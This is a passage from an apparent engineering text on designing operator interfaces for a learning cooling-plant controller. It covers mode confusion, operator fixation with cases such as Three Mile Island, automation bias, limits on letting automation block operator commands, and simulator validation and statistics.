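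Each repair removes different pairs. A separate key for each mode eliminates the crossed change, because pressing the *act alone* key always selects *act alone*. A counter showing "6 of 10 accepted" gives a new operator the missing information, but only if they look at it. The controller can also be made to get the operator's approval before it starts acting alone, so that it no longer changes mode by itself. Dropping the rule has the same effect and leaves less to explain. The designers should repeat the check after each repair, because removing one pair can make another reachable.

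The check shows which kinds of confusion are possible but not how often they will happen. Its results also depend on what the designers assume about the operator. For example, the cruise-control check finds the dangerous pair only if the list of possible events includes forgetting.

According to Degani and Heymann, logical statements make up more than 80% of the code in modern automatic flight control systems, so these systems are well suited to diagrams of states and transitions. The cooling plant's process model is harder to draw this way because it calculates setpoints from continuous readings and its weights change with training. The designers should therefore put the rules for changing modes in a fixed program, like the one that enforces overrides, and test the learned setpoints in other ways.

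### When the name stays the same and the behaviour changes

Suppose that in spring, the controller in *act alone* mode raises the setpoint only after the cooling load has fallen. After retraining, it predicts the fall and raises the setpoint half an hour earlier. The label correctly reads *act alone* in both cases, but an operator who sees the water warming while the load is still high may suspect a faulty sensor. The controller's behaviour has changed and the operator's expectation has not, which is a form of missed change that a label showing only the mode cannot reveal.

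Automation that does not learn has caused similar trouble. In the survey by Sarter and Woods, 54 reports described the flight computer rejecting what pilots typed. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same entry. Pilots often ran into this problem under time pressure, and in some cases it contributed to an aircraft leaving its assigned altitude. In the altitude-capture incident, the same action in the same mode could also have two different effects, depending on a number the pilot could not see.

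These studies all involved fixed software, so the claim that a learning controller will confuse operators in the same way is an inference. The confusion could be worse, because a plant may retrain a controller every month and nobody writes the changes line by line. It could also be milder, because many retrainings will change the setpoint by only a few hundredths of a degree.

Engineers can also find out which retrainings matter to operators by comparing the old and new versions before a release. In 30 days, the cooling plant's controller makes 8,640 proposals. Suppose the two versions' proposals differ by more than 0.3 °C in 346 cases (4%), and about 260 of these fall in the late morning on hot days. The engineers can then write in the notice to operators that the controller now lowers the setpoint earlier on hot days. This is more useful than a new version number, which shows only that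 something has changed.

The controller may try some setpoints as experiments, as BCOOLER sometimes did. The screen should also label these as experiments so that the operator does not mistake them for a new policy.

### Matching the remedies to the divergences

A remedy that works for one divergence may do nothing for another. The ratings in this table are based on how each remedy works, not on an experiment comparing them.

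| Remedy | Missed change | Imagined change | Crossed change | New behaviour under the same name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewer modes** | Fewer changes to miss | Fewer modes to confuse | Fewer wrong modes to end up in | No effect |
| **Salient notice of a change** | Strong, if the operator sees it | No effect, since nothing changed | Helps if it names the new mode | Helps only if retraining also triggers a notice |
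| **Consent before a change** | Prevents changes the operator did not approve | No effect | Helps if the request names the new mode | Can cover the installation of a new version |
| **Preview of the next action** | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it, one action at a time |
| **Change log** | Explains it afterwards | Shows that no change took place | Shows the order of events | Lists the versions |
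| **Cross-check** | May catch it | May catch it | May catch it | Works only if people compare expected actions, not mode names |

Having fewer modes gives operators fewer ways to be wrong about which one is active. With *n* modes, an operator can mistake the active mode for another in *n* × (*n* − 1) ways, so two modes allow two mismatches and three allow six. The cooling plant has six configurations, counting whether the display manager is on, and these allow 30 mismatches, though not all of them are dangerous or even reachable. The plant could drop *act with consent* if operators rarely use it, but they would then have to choose between typing every setpoint themselves and letting the controller change setpoints without their approval.

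*Salient notice.* Rosenkrans reports Boeing research in which 30 to 40% of mode changes went undetected even though the display highlighted them. A brief flash is therefore weak protection. In the cooling plant, the notice should appear beside the setpoint and stay there until the operator acknowledges it, though an operator can acknowledge a notice without reading it. An operator who wrongly believes the mode has changed needs a permanent display of the active mode, because there is no change to announce.

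Clamann's results, described earlier, support having the computer ask the operator before it changes mode. Under the ten-acceptance rule, however, the computer would ask to act alone just after the operator had pressed the accept key ten times, and the operator might press it again out of habit. The request should therefore use a different key and state the consequence, for example "Future setpoints will take effect without your approval".

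The preview is the most broadly useful remedy because it shows what the controller is about to do, whatever the operator believes about its mode. A message such as "8.0 °C at 14:05 unless you stop it" warns an operator who thinks the controller still needs consent. The preview also stays accurate after retraining if the software takes it directly from the controller's next command. But it covers only one action, so an operator may find 8 °C reasonable at 14:05 without realising that the controller is due to raise the setpoint again ten minutes later. The preview should therefore cover the next half hour wherever the controller can calculate its actions that far ahead.

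A log of mode changes makes it quicker to find the cause of mode confusion, though it does not prevent the confusion itself. Each entry should give the time, the old and new modes, and whether the operator, a rule or an engineer made the change. The log is most useful at a change of shift and after a surprise, when the operator wants to know how the controller got into its present mode.

A cross-check by a second person may catch what the first has missed, but this is far from certain. Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed at San Francisco in 2013. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the contributing factors in the accident report included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems and the inadequate description of them in the aircraft's documentation and the airline's training. They also included the crew's nonstandard communication about using those systems and inadequate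 supervision by the instructor, who was the monitoring pilot.

Aviation authorities still rely heavily on good practice by crews. A safety advisory from ICAO (2022), the United Nations aviation agency, encourages practices that keep crews aware of the active mode and gives airlines a sample policy for using automation. Such a policy can help when the display shows the information crews need but they have not looked at it. In the altitude-capture incident, it could not have helped the crew find out where the manoeuvre had begun.

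Operators can also use the automation's physical actions as a cross-check. In van den Eijkel's experiment, 20 airline pilots faced a simulated engine failure and ice build-up, with and without the autopilot. Pilots who rested their hands on the controls detected the problems significantly sooner. More attentive pilots may have been more likely to keep their hands there, so the contact may not explain the whole difference. The cooling plant has no control column, but its screen can show compressor speeds and valve positions beside the mode, so the operator sees the controller's actions before the water temperature changes.

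The mode display could combine these remedies in one line: "*Act with consent* since 13:20, selected by operator. Next: 7.5 °C at 14:05 if you accept." An operator could use it to answer three of the questions that Woods and Sarter heard from pilots: what the automation is doing now, what it will do next, and how it got into its present mode. At the start of a shift, the new operator could cover the line, predict the controller's next action, and then uncover the line to check the prediction. Naming the mode correctly would not be enough to pass this check, because an operator can know the name and still expect the controller to behave as it did last month.

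## Helping operators abandon a mistaken interpretation

An operator who knows which mode the controller is in can still be wrong about what is happening in the plant. Such mistakes are common because the first readings of a fault often fit several causes. They become dangerous when the operator keeps the first explanation after later readings contradict it.

### What counts as fixation

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) defines fixation as a persistent failure to revise an assessment or a course of action despite available cues that could have prompted a revision. Someone who simply lacks the knowledge to interpret a reading is not fixated. The book also describes three patterns of fixation that De Keyser and Woods identified in 1990.

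- *Everything but that*: the operators consider many explanations but never the right one, and jump from one action to another without success.
- *This and nothing else*: they stay with one explanation or strategy, repeating an action or rechecking the same readings, often while noticing that nothing has improved.
- *Everything is OK*: they do not react to signs of trouble, and find reasons to dismiss them.

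If the cooling plant had a slow refrigerant leak, an operator showing the first pattern might blame a pump, then a valve, then a sensor. In the second pattern, the operator might keep lowering the setpoint, and in the third, might decide that warm water is normal on a hot day. Software could detect repeated commands fairly easily. The third pattern would be much harder to detect, because an operator who wrongly thinks all is well behaves much like one who is right.

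In *Momentary lapse of control*, Dehais, Hodgetts and colleagues use "perseveration" to mean persisting with a decision or strategy despite information that contradicts it. In one of their cases, a woman died after routine surgery. The team could not insert a breathing tube or ventilate her, and kept trying to insert the tube for 35 minutes, although they could have opened her windpipe surgically.

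### When a wrong diagnosis is still reasonable

Some faults would mislead almost anyone at first. Woods and colleagues describe garden-path problems, in which strong early cues suggest a plausible but wrong answer and later, usually weaker cues suggest the right one.

An invented case shows the difference between such a mistake and fixation. The cooling plant's water starts to warm, and the operator considers a high cooling load and a refrigerant leak equally likely. The load reading then rises, which is four times as likely if the load is to blame. Three further readings follow, each twice as likely if there is a leak. If the readings are independent of one another once the cause is given, the chance that the load is to blame changes like this:

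> 50% → 80% after the load reading → 67% → 50% → 33%

The operator was right to blame the load at 80%, even though the leak was the real cause. By the last reading, a leak was twice as likely as a high load, and an operator who still did not look for another cause was fixated on the load.

Revising an interpretation too readily also causes problems. Woods and colleagues point out that false alarms are common in many systems, and that a person who shifts attention to every new signal may never form a coherent picture of the situation. They found little research on how people manage the conflict between keeping an interpretation and revising it.

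### Why people keep a wrong explanation

An operator's first explanation of a problem affects where they look next. Woods and colleagues review accounts in which the early events of an incident bring certain knowledge to mind, and that knowledge shapes how people interpret later ones. An operator who blames the load will naturally open the load page, which doesn't show signs of a leak.

People can also explain away contradictory evidence. In the leak example, an operator who judges each new reading from the original 80% estimate will think each time that the load is still the more likely cause, at 67%. Each dismissal seems reasonable, but the readings together favour a leak. A display that shows them together would make this mistake less likely.

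Attention narrows under pressure, too. Dehais and colleagues cite experiments in which people absorbed in a demanding visual task did not notice audible alarms. The co-pilot of Air France flight 447 kept commanding a steep climb despite more than 70 stall warnings. On United Airlines flight 173 in 1978, the pilots delayed landing while they dealt with a faulty landing-gear indication, forgot to check the fuel, and crashed near Portland.

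Heavy load may also lead people to simplify their picture of the situation. Woods and colleagues describe a 1993 simulator study by Fischer, Orasanu and Montalvo in which flight crews handled several problems at once. The less effective crews simplified the situation, paid less attention to how the problems affected one another, and often exchanged one problem for another. Each problem had its own written procedure, so the difficulty lay in combining the procedures.

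Woods and colleagues describe another incident, in which people failed to recall useful knowledge. During heart surgery, a device accidentally let a drug that lowers blood pressure flow freely into the patient. The physicians had switched the device off, so they ruled it out as the cause of the low blood pressure, but the fluid path was still open and a metal shield hid the emptying bag. The physicians still gave exactly the right drugs to raise the pressure, and the patient suffered no lasting harm. A team can therefore keep a process safe for a while without knowing what is wrong with it.

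Dehais and colleagues link perseveration to reduced activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and control. In one simplified landing experiment, a financial incentive made people more willing to continue landing when they should have stopped. Those who decided badly showed less activity in this region. The finding is a correlation from a simple task, and the researchers call for more studies of real operators. The experiment still suggests caution about paying a cooling plant's operators a bonus for saving energy, since the bonus could discourage them from abandoning an economical setpoint.

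### Three Mile Island

Several of these mechanisms probably contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny published its investigation later that year. The accident centred on the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. The tank normally contains water and steam, and the steam acts as a cushion that controls the pressure. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high.

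| Time from the start | What happened | What the crew saw and believed |
|---|---|---|
| **First seconds** | Pumps supplying the steam generators stopped. The relief valve opened and the reactor shut down, but the valve then stuck open | A light went out, and the crew concluded that the valve had closed |
| **2 minutes** | The pressure fell, and emergency cooling pumps started automatically | The water level in the pressurizer was rising, so the crew believed the system had too much water |
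| **About 4½ minutes** | The crew stopped one emergency pump and greatly reduced the flow from the other | They wanted to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, as their training had stressed |
| **8 minutes** | An operator found closed valves that were blocking a backup water supply to the steam generators, and opened them | The crew now had a second fault to think about |
| **73 to 100 minutes** | The crew switched off the main coolant pumps | The pumps were vibrating, and the crew feared damage |
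| **2 hours 22 minutes** | The crew closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak | The pressure began to recover |

The light showed only that the electrical signal to open the valve had stopped. Kwok and Burns note in *Design of Advanced Graphical Displays for the Turbine-Generator Systems* that the light did not show the valve's actual position and that no instrument showed the exact water level in the reactor core. The crew inferred the amount of water in the whole system from the level in the pressurizer. That inference normally worked, but here water was escaping through the valve at the top of the pressurizer while steam formed elsewhere in the system, so the level rose although the reactor was losing water.

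The falling pressure contradicted the idea that there was too much water. So did high temperatures in the pipe downstream of the relief valve, but the crew attributed those to a valve leak that had usually kept the pipe hot before the accident.

Accounts conflict on how the crew found the leak. One operator testified both that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing the backup valve and that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. Closing it may therefore have been a lucky guess, although the accident is often described as a success for a fresh observer. The crew still did not fully understand the situation after closing the valve, since they took almost another hour to restore the emergency flow. By then the core was badly damaged. The commission concluded that the event would have been relatively insignificant if the crew had kept the emergency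 cooling running through the early stages.

### Why the right reading looks obvious afterwards

Anyone who knows about the stuck valve will see the hot pipe as a clear clue. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe experiments that show this impression is unreliable. In the standard design, which Fischhoff first used in 1975, researchers describe an event to several groups, tell some of them how it ended, and ask everyone how likely the possible endings had been. People who know an ending judge it more likely than people who do not, even when the researchers told them to ignore it and warned them about the effect. They also misremember what they had expected.

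Knowing the outcome also affects judgements of quality. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anaesthesiologists assessed descriptions of medical care that were identical except for the outcome. They consistently rated the care substandard when the patient had come to harm and acceptable when the outcome was neutral. Cook and Woods (1994) conclude in *Operating at the Sharp End* that calling something "human error" is a social judgement made after the event, and that an investigation should start from the label instead of ending with it.

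Engineers might use past upsets to train a learning controller to recognise when an operator is fixated on a mistaken interpretation. If they label those upsets knowing the outcome, they will find fixation wherever things ended badly, and the controller will learn the same hindsight bias. A better procedure is to show several experienced operators only the screens and alarms that the original operator had at each moment, without revealing the outcome, and ask what they would conclude. If most of them would have reached the same conclusion at that point, the original operator's interpretation was reasonable.

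### How often simulated crews corrected themselves

Simulators avoid part of the hindsight problem because researchers know the fault in advance and can watch every crew deal with it. In trials around 1980, Westinghouse tested two prototype panels that brought together a reactor's main safety readings. According to Westinghouse's *Evaluation of safety-parameter display concepts*, the participants were licensed operators undergoing retraining, who faced seven simulated accidents. Woods summarised the findings in a paper attached to Dick (1983), *Meeting Summary, Westinghouse Report WCAP-10170, Emergency Response Facility Design and V&V Process*, an NRC memorandum.

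The crews had little trouble detecting the first failure, but they had difficulty with later failures and with their own mistakes. When they misidentified the plant's state or had trouble carrying out an action, they generally did not correct the problem before the test ended. Most of the corrections that were made came from the instructor, who was outside the crew, or took a relatively long time, up to eight minutes.

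James Reason's 1990 book *Human Error* summarises data that Woods published in 1984 from 99 simulated emergency scenarios with 23 experienced crews. The crews noticed about half of the errors they made in carrying out actions, but none of their misreadings of the plant's state, which only outsiders discovered.

The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense, because an operator who misreads the plant and then acts correctly on that reading sees what they meant to do. They have less reason to suspect an error than an operator who presses the wrong button and sees a result they did not intend.

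Still, crews probably recover more often in practice than a rate of zero suggests. A simulated emergency ends after a limited time, perhaps before the crew would have recovered. The crew at Three Mile Island took more than two hours to stop the leak. The counts in the 1983 summary also leave out errors that crews corrected with the help of Westinghouse's own panel, so they cover only unaided recovery. The crews in the simulations worked with control rooms from around 1980, and later displays may make mistakes easier to notice. Even so, designers should not assume that an operator who has misread a fault will notice the mistake in time.

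### How a preference model can feed a mistake

If the operator wrongly blames the load, an accurate preference model will predict that the operator will choose the load page. As with page A earlier, the display manager can then become less helpful as its predictions become more accurate.

The effect could be large. Suppose an operator who blames the load would still open the refrigerant page in one look in five. If the looks are independent, the chance of not seeing that page in six looks is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If the display manager keeps supplying the load page and the operator opens the refrigerant page in only one look in 20, the chance rises to 0.95⁶, or 74%. These figures are invented, but they show that a modest convenience can remove most of the operator's chances of discovering the mistake by accident.

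No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a display that learns operators' preferences makes a misleading fault harder to diagnose than one that does not. The risk that such a display may reinforce a mistaken interpretation is inferred from evidence that people search selectively and from what a preference model is designed to do. That inference is strong enough to justify a simple precaution. During an upset, the preference model should stop selecting pages, and the process model should be used to highlight the readings that differ most from its predictions.

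The process model can have the same problem if it keeps training during a slow leak, because it may learn to treat the falling refrigerant pressure as normal. The comparison should therefore use a version of the model frozen before the readings began to drift.

### Showing what does not fit

The Westinghouse trials give some evidence that better feedback helps people find mistakes. In one case, an operator mistook one gauge for another and reported that a damaged steam generator was empty. A colleague saw from the panel that it still held water. In another, a supervisor saw that water was still flowing to a steam generator that the crew thought they had shut off. Some crews also found that conditions in the steam generator they suspected did not match their diagnosis.

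Crews consulted the panel based on Westinghouse's ideas 40 times, and Woods counted 36 of these consultations as successful. The other panel had 15 unsuccessful consultations. Its trend displays updated only every 30 seconds and took 10 seconds to respond, so a display's quality matters as much as its purpose. However, Westinghouse was testing its own design and did not compare crews with and without a panel. The NRC's staff thought the finished display might need further tests.

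In the cooling plant, the interface could ask the operator to select a suspected cause and then show which readings fit it. If the operator chooses "high load", the screen might also show one or two rival causes.

| Reading | High load predicts | Refrigerant leak predicts | Actual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pressure entering the compressor** | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| **Condenser pressure** | Higher | Lower | Lower |
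| **Compressor current** | Higher | Lower | Unchanged |

This table puts the contradictions side by side, which makes it harder for the operator to dismiss them one at a time. It also includes a reading that fits neither explanation, because leaving it out would make the leak look more certain than it is.

Woods and colleagues list being unable to think of an alternative as a possible cause of fixation, so showing operators a list of rival explanations should help. But this is an inference from that cause, and the Westinghouse trials did not test such a list. The list could even encourage a new fixation if it omits the true cause. It should always include "none of these", and engineers should write it from known faults instead of letting the preference model shorten it to the causes that operators usually pick.

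### Bringing in a fresh observer

Woods and colleagues report that a person or team usually breaks out of a fixation only when someone brings a fresh view. They describe several ways to arrange this, such as adding a person with a different background, having some team members form their views separately, or appointing a devil's advocate to criticise the group's assessment.

The simulator evidence that an outsider can help operators abandon a mistaken interpretation has a weakness. The outsider in the 1983 account was an instructor, who would normally know which fault the simulator was running. A colleague who walks into a real control room has not built up the wrong explanation, but does not know what the fault is.

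Technology can also give supervisors and operators separate views of a plant. The NRC describes a computerised control room where the supervisor could read plant data directly instead of asking the operators for values, while the operators had better alarms and displays of their own. The agency suggests that these independent perspectives may increase the chance of detecting and correcting a wrong assessment, which is a reasonable expectation but not a measured result.

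If the cooling plant has only one operator on a shift, the observer could be an engineer on call. The engineer should look at the plant's readings for a minute or two before hearing the operator's explanation. The readings should be on the standard pages, because a copy of the operator's screen would pass on whatever selection the operator and the display manager had already made. The interface could suggest the call when the water has stayed outside its limits for ten minutes despite three similar corrections. This rule doesn't require working out what the operator is thinking, and a needless call takes only a few minutes.

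### Briefly removing the display

All these remedies assume that the operator will look at the new information. But as Dehais and colleagues point out, another alarm may not help an operator who is so absorbed that they missed the first, and a cascade of alarms can make matters worse.

One proposed method, called cognitive countermeasures, is for the interface to briefly remove the information the operator is concentrating on and replace it with an explicit message. The operator does not have to decide to look away, because the display has already changed. A review by its proponents reports successful tests with pilots in a flight simulator in 2003 and with people working with unmanned vehicles in 2013, but gives no effect sizes. The method therefore has some experimental support in vehicle control, but these tests did not cover process plants.

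A related method is to show the operator what to do. In a preliminary study from 2012, a short video of the required action, such as pulling back the control stick, roughly halved people's response time. The researchers attributed this to mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when a person performs an action and when they watch it, but designers can use the result without accepting that explanation. A video only helps if it shows the right action, which is far from guaranteed when the cause of an upset is in dispute.

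The plant's ordinary display rules forbid removing a page that someone is using. Dehais and colleagues accept that doing so could disrupt the task, and would reserve it for cases where a change of strategy is imperative. In the cooling plant, one such case might be when a compressor will trip within two minutes and the operator has not responded to its alarm. The second screen could go blank for one second, show "Condenser pressure critical: 2 minutes to trip", and return to the previous page after five seconds. The first screen and any half-typed command should stay unchanged. A fixed alarm limit should trigger the change, because a learned guess about the operator's attention would sometimes blank a page they urgently needed.

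Countermeasures of this kind also have little effect on people who persist deliberately, because they will probably ignore the message. Dehais and colleagues distinguish these people, who have considered the risk and decided to continue, from those caught in a wrong strategy without realising it. Some who persist deliberately will be overconfident, but others will know something that the system does not.

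### When the controller is wrong and the operator is right

Any method that can lead operators to abandon a mistaken interpretation can also lead them to abandon a correct one. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow bad advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

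Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both kinds of error in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. Some participants followed a recommendation from a usually reliable aid even when it contradicted their training and instruments that were always correct. People in the spacecraft simulation described earlier made this same kind of error.

In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the correct rating in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare cases with right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how many radiologists gave up a correct view of their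 own. Control room operators also keep receiving new evidence from the process, unlike radiologists reading a mammogram.

The benefit of a controller challenging an operator's reading depends on whether the operator can tell justified challenges from unjustified ones. In an invented example, the operator's first reading is right in 80 of 100 upsets. The controller challenges 15 of the 20 wrong readings and 20 of the 80 right ones, and its alternative is correct whenever the operator is wrong.

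| How the operator responds | Wrong readings corrected | Right readings abandoned | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignores every challenge** | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| **Accepts every challenge** | 15 | 20 | 75 |
| **Accepts about half of the unjustified ones and two-thirds of the justified ones** | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| **Checks the evidence and mostly judges well** | 12 | 4 | 88 |

The controller detects three-quarters of the operator's mistakes, but an operator who accepts every challenge leaves the plant worse off than if there were no challenges. The third row shows that an operator who is only slightly better than chance at telling correct challenges from wrong ones gains nothing. Challenges should therefore present readings that the operator can check, without a confident verdict.

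It may also help to have operators state their own interpretation before they see the controller's. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their decision before showing the AI's, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least. In the cooling plant, asking operators for a suspected cause before showing them the rival causes has the same purpose, although there may be no time for it in a fast upset.

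Agreement between the operator and the controller can also mislead. If the controller learned its diagnoses from operators' past choices, its agreement is almost no extra evidence that the operator's interpretation is right. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, both will be wrong. The interface should show where the controller's evidence comes from, because a reading from an independent instrument is better evidence than a second diagnosis based on the same sensor.

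### What this means for blocking an action

A rule that machines should overrule people who persist would have helped at Three Mile Island but made the Boeing 737 MAX accidents worse. At Three Mile Island, the plant would have avoided most of the damage if it had prevented the crew from reducing the emergency cooling. On the 737 MAX, the automation repeatedly acted against pilots who were right, because a single sensor was wrong.

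The expected-loss rule cannot settle when to take over from an operator, because it requires the probability that the operator is mistaken, which the controller cannot reliably estimate. Repeated refusals may result from fixation, local knowledge or a bad process model. Frequent operator errors weaken the case for deferring, but the studies of fixation do not show that a learning controller would be right more often in the unusual conditions where people become fixated.

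For the cooling plant, a suspicion that the operator is fixated should be enough to change a display, ask a question or call a colleague, but not to block a command. When a command conflicts with the readings, the interface can show the conflict and resist the command while still letting the operator go ahead.

Blocking an operator's command is justified when the block does not depend on a diagnosis. For example, stopping the last water pump while a compressor is running could freeze the water inside the chiller, whatever caused the upset. A fixed program can prevent this, whether or not the operator is fixated, by checking the pump and the compressor with independent sensors.

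In other cases, the plant can gain time without taking control away from the operator. The physicians who had not found the source of the drug still kept their patient's blood pressure up. Similarly, the cooling plant could start a standby chiller when the water nears its limit, show that it has done so, and leave the operator free to stop it. The extra chiller uses some electricity, but the water stays cold while the operator and the engineer work out which explanation is right.

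## Testing the shared interface and monitoring it in service

Tests are still needed to show whether the cooling plant's own operators can work with its controller, and checks must continue as both change. O'Hara and Higgins report that a 2015 Nuclear Energy Agency workshop favoured testing in phases, starting early in the design and ending with integrated system validation. This last phase tests whether trained operators can run the plant safely with the complete set of screens, controls, software and procedures.

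### Five steps to full use

The cooling plant could introduce its controller in this order. The periods and percentages are invented.

| Step | What the plant must show first | What sends it back a step |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Desk review** | Written rules exist for modes, priorities and overrides | Nothing: the designers correct the rules and repeat the review |
| **2. Simulator trials with plant operators** | The formal mode check leaves no dangerous mismatch, and every override works in tests of the fixed program | A crew gets into a mismatch that the check missed, or an override fails |
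| **3. Trial running in *advise*** | Crews stay within every pass/fail limit in the simulator | The controller's proposals are worse with real sensors than they were in the simulator |
| **4. Limited authority** | Engineers judge at least 98% of proposals acceptable over three months that include hot weather | The controller drives the water outside its limits, or a crew misses a mode change |
| **5. Full use** | Three months pass without either event, and operators catch wrong proposals as often as they did in the simulator | Operators catch fewer of them, or a repair or retraining changes many proposals |

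In the fourth step, the controller would at first need consent for each setpoint. It would then act alone, but only between 7 and 8 °C and on day shifts while an engineer is on site.

The desk review comes first because it takes little effort and removes faults that would waste a crew's time. The NRC likewise expects designers to resolve significant problems from earlier reviews before beginning integrated system validation.

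A trial in *advise* exposes the controller to real weather, dirty sensors and unplanned maintenance while an operator decides whether to apply each setpoint. The controller for the Japanese distillation column spent six months in such a trial before it ran the column alone. But the trial does not show how operators will behave once setpoints take effect without their approval, and it can also confuse them. The NRC warns that old and new interfaces running side by side may show different values for the same measurement, and that people may use a new screen without realising that it does not yet control anything. The trial screen should therefore carry a permanent label such as "Advice only: does not change the setpoint".

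Any operator should be able to return the controller to *advise* at once. Giving it more authority should require approval from someone who did not design it. The NRC applies this rule to the people who run a validation, who may work for the same company as the designers but must never have belonged to the design team.

Not every retraining needs new simulator trials. The NRC's criteria call for validation when a modification changes what people do or how demanding it is, and allow designers to skip it for minor changes. If a new controller version differs from the old one by a few hundredths of a degree, replaying past upsets is enough. If it begins to lower the setpoint half an hour earlier on hot days, operators should experience that behaviour in the simulator first. Engineers should keep the models frozen during each formal trial.

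### Four cases for the simulator

Either the controller or the operator can be wrong about the plant, so the simulator scenarios should cover all four combinations.

| | Operator reads the plant correctly | Operator misreads the plant |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller is right** | The load falls and the controller proposes 8 °C. A good crew lets the change go ahead | Refrigerant is leaking, but the early readings suggest a high load. The controller highlights the low pressures, and a good crew changes its diagnosis |
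| **Controller is wrong** | A load sensor sticks and the controller raises the setpoint. A good crew overrides it, and the override lasts | Both rely on a thermometer that reads 1 °C too low. A good crew discovers this from an independent instrument or a colleague |

The two cases on the right are harder to stage because researchers cannot instruct an experienced operator to be mistaken. They can begin with misleading readings or with a handover note that contains a plausible wrong diagnosis. Some crews will not be misled, so the researchers should ask every crew for its suspected cause at a fixed point in every scenario and sort the runs by the answers. If the early readings mislead 60% of crews, about 12 of 20 runs will be usable.

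Many trials of automation include only the case where the controller fails and an alert operator saves the plant, so overriding is always correct. Suppose a crew scores a point when it overrides a wrong decision or leaves a right one alone. In such a trial, a crew that overrides almost everything would get nearly every point, and a crew that checks the evidence first could hardly score higher.

| | Overrides quickly | Checks first |
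|---|---|---|
| **Wrong decisions overridden** | 95% | 85% |
| **Right decisions overridden** | 60% | 10% |
| **Score if the controller is always wrong** | 95% | 85% |
| **Score if it is wrong half the time** | 68% | 88% |
| **Score if it is wrong 5% of the time** | 43% | 90% |

The trial that tests only controller failures ranks the crews in the wrong order. A designer who used it to choose between two interfaces would pick the one that made operators more suspicious of the controller, even if those operators overrode most of its good decisions in service.

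The NRC also warns that participants may try to work out how their performance is supposed to vary and behave accordingly. A crew that has seen six controller failures in a row will expect a seventh. The NRC therefore wants each crew to get a similar range of scenarios in a different order. It advises against assigning scenarios at random unless there are many crews, because a few random draws can easily give one crew all the hard cases. Some runs should also be long and uneventful, since a session with a fault every ten minutes does not test whether operators can stay vigilant, which Bainbridge doubted.

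The choice of participants matters as much as the scenarios. Under the NRC's criteria, participants should represent the real workforce, so trainers and engineers should not take the place of operators. The criteria also exclude members of the design organisation, crews picked for their good performance and anyone who took part in earlier evaluations. Participants should train until their performance stops improving, but should not practise the test scenarios. A cooling plant with eight operators would soon run out of eligible participants. It could keep three operators out of the early tests or borrow some from a similar plant.

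### Choosing and reading the measures

A good process outcome does not prove that the interface worked. O'Hara and Higgins call the plant's performance the "bottom line", but point out that a crew may achieve good performance despite a poor understanding of the situation or a workload it could not sustain. The cooling plant needs several measures, each of which can mislead in a different way.

| Measure | How to record it | How it can mislead |
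|---|---|---|
| **Process outcome** | Minutes with the water outside 6 to 9 °C, and energy used | A lucky crew and a skilled one can get the same result |
| **Time to notice a mode change** | From the change until an operator mentions it or acts on it | Crews that never notice disappear from the average |
| **Time to recover** | From the fault until the water is back within limits and stays there | Part of the delay belongs to the plant, whoever is operating it |
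| **Correct and incorrect overrides** | Engineers judge each decision without knowing the outcome | One count without the other rewards overriding or passivity |
| **Workload** | Ratings after each run, sometimes with heart or brain recordings | A very low workload can be a problem too |
| **Situation awareness** | The simulator pauses, the screens go blank, and operators answer questions about the plant and the mode | Operators who rate their own awareness may be confidently wrong |

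Suppose seven of ten crews notice a mode change after an average of 40 seconds, and the other three have not noticed it when the run ends ten minutes after the change. Reporting the 40-second average would hide the most serious result. It is better to report that seven of ten crews noticed within ten minutes and to count the other three as failures.

The NRC asks designers to label each measure in advance as pass/fail or diagnostic. Pass/fail measures determine whether the design is acceptable, while diagnostic ones help explain the result. The plant could use the water temperature, the time to notice a mode change and the success of each override as pass/fail measures, and treat the ratings as diagnostic. The limits can come from an engineering requirement, a comparison with one existing system or many earlier ones, or expert judgement. The NRC also expects a margin, because performance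 may vary more in service than in a test. If the process can tolerate ten minutes of warm water, the pass limit might be seven minutes.

Averages can also hide a weak crew. In a 2015 method that O'Hara and Higgins describe, Skraaning and Strand judge a control room by the lowest scores as well as the typical ones, and look for consistent patterns across crews, scenarios and measures. If operators say they understood the plant but answer the factual questions badly, the researchers need to explain the conflict before relying on either result.

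Changing modes complicates the scoring. In its validation guidance, the NRC tells designers to list the main tasks in each scenario so that observers can record any that nobody performed. Higgins and colleagues judge this insufficient for adaptive automation because the operator's tasks change with the configuration. In the cooling plant, not typing a setpoint is an omission in *advise* but correct behaviour in *act alone*. The observers therefore need a separate task list for each mode and a log of when each mode was active.

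### What a small trial can prove

Suppose the crews complete 60 independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

The result does not rule out a failure rate as high as 5%, but it does not mean that 5% of upsets will end in failure. If the plant has 40 such upsets a year, a 5% rate would mean two failures a year. When no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single failure in 60 trials raises the limit to almost 8%.

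The word "independent" is important. Sixty runs might come from 12 crews that each complete five scenarios, and a crew that misunderstands the mode display in one scenario will probably misunderstand it in the others. Statisticians often approximate the effect with this formula:

> effective number of trials = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per crew − 1) × correlation)

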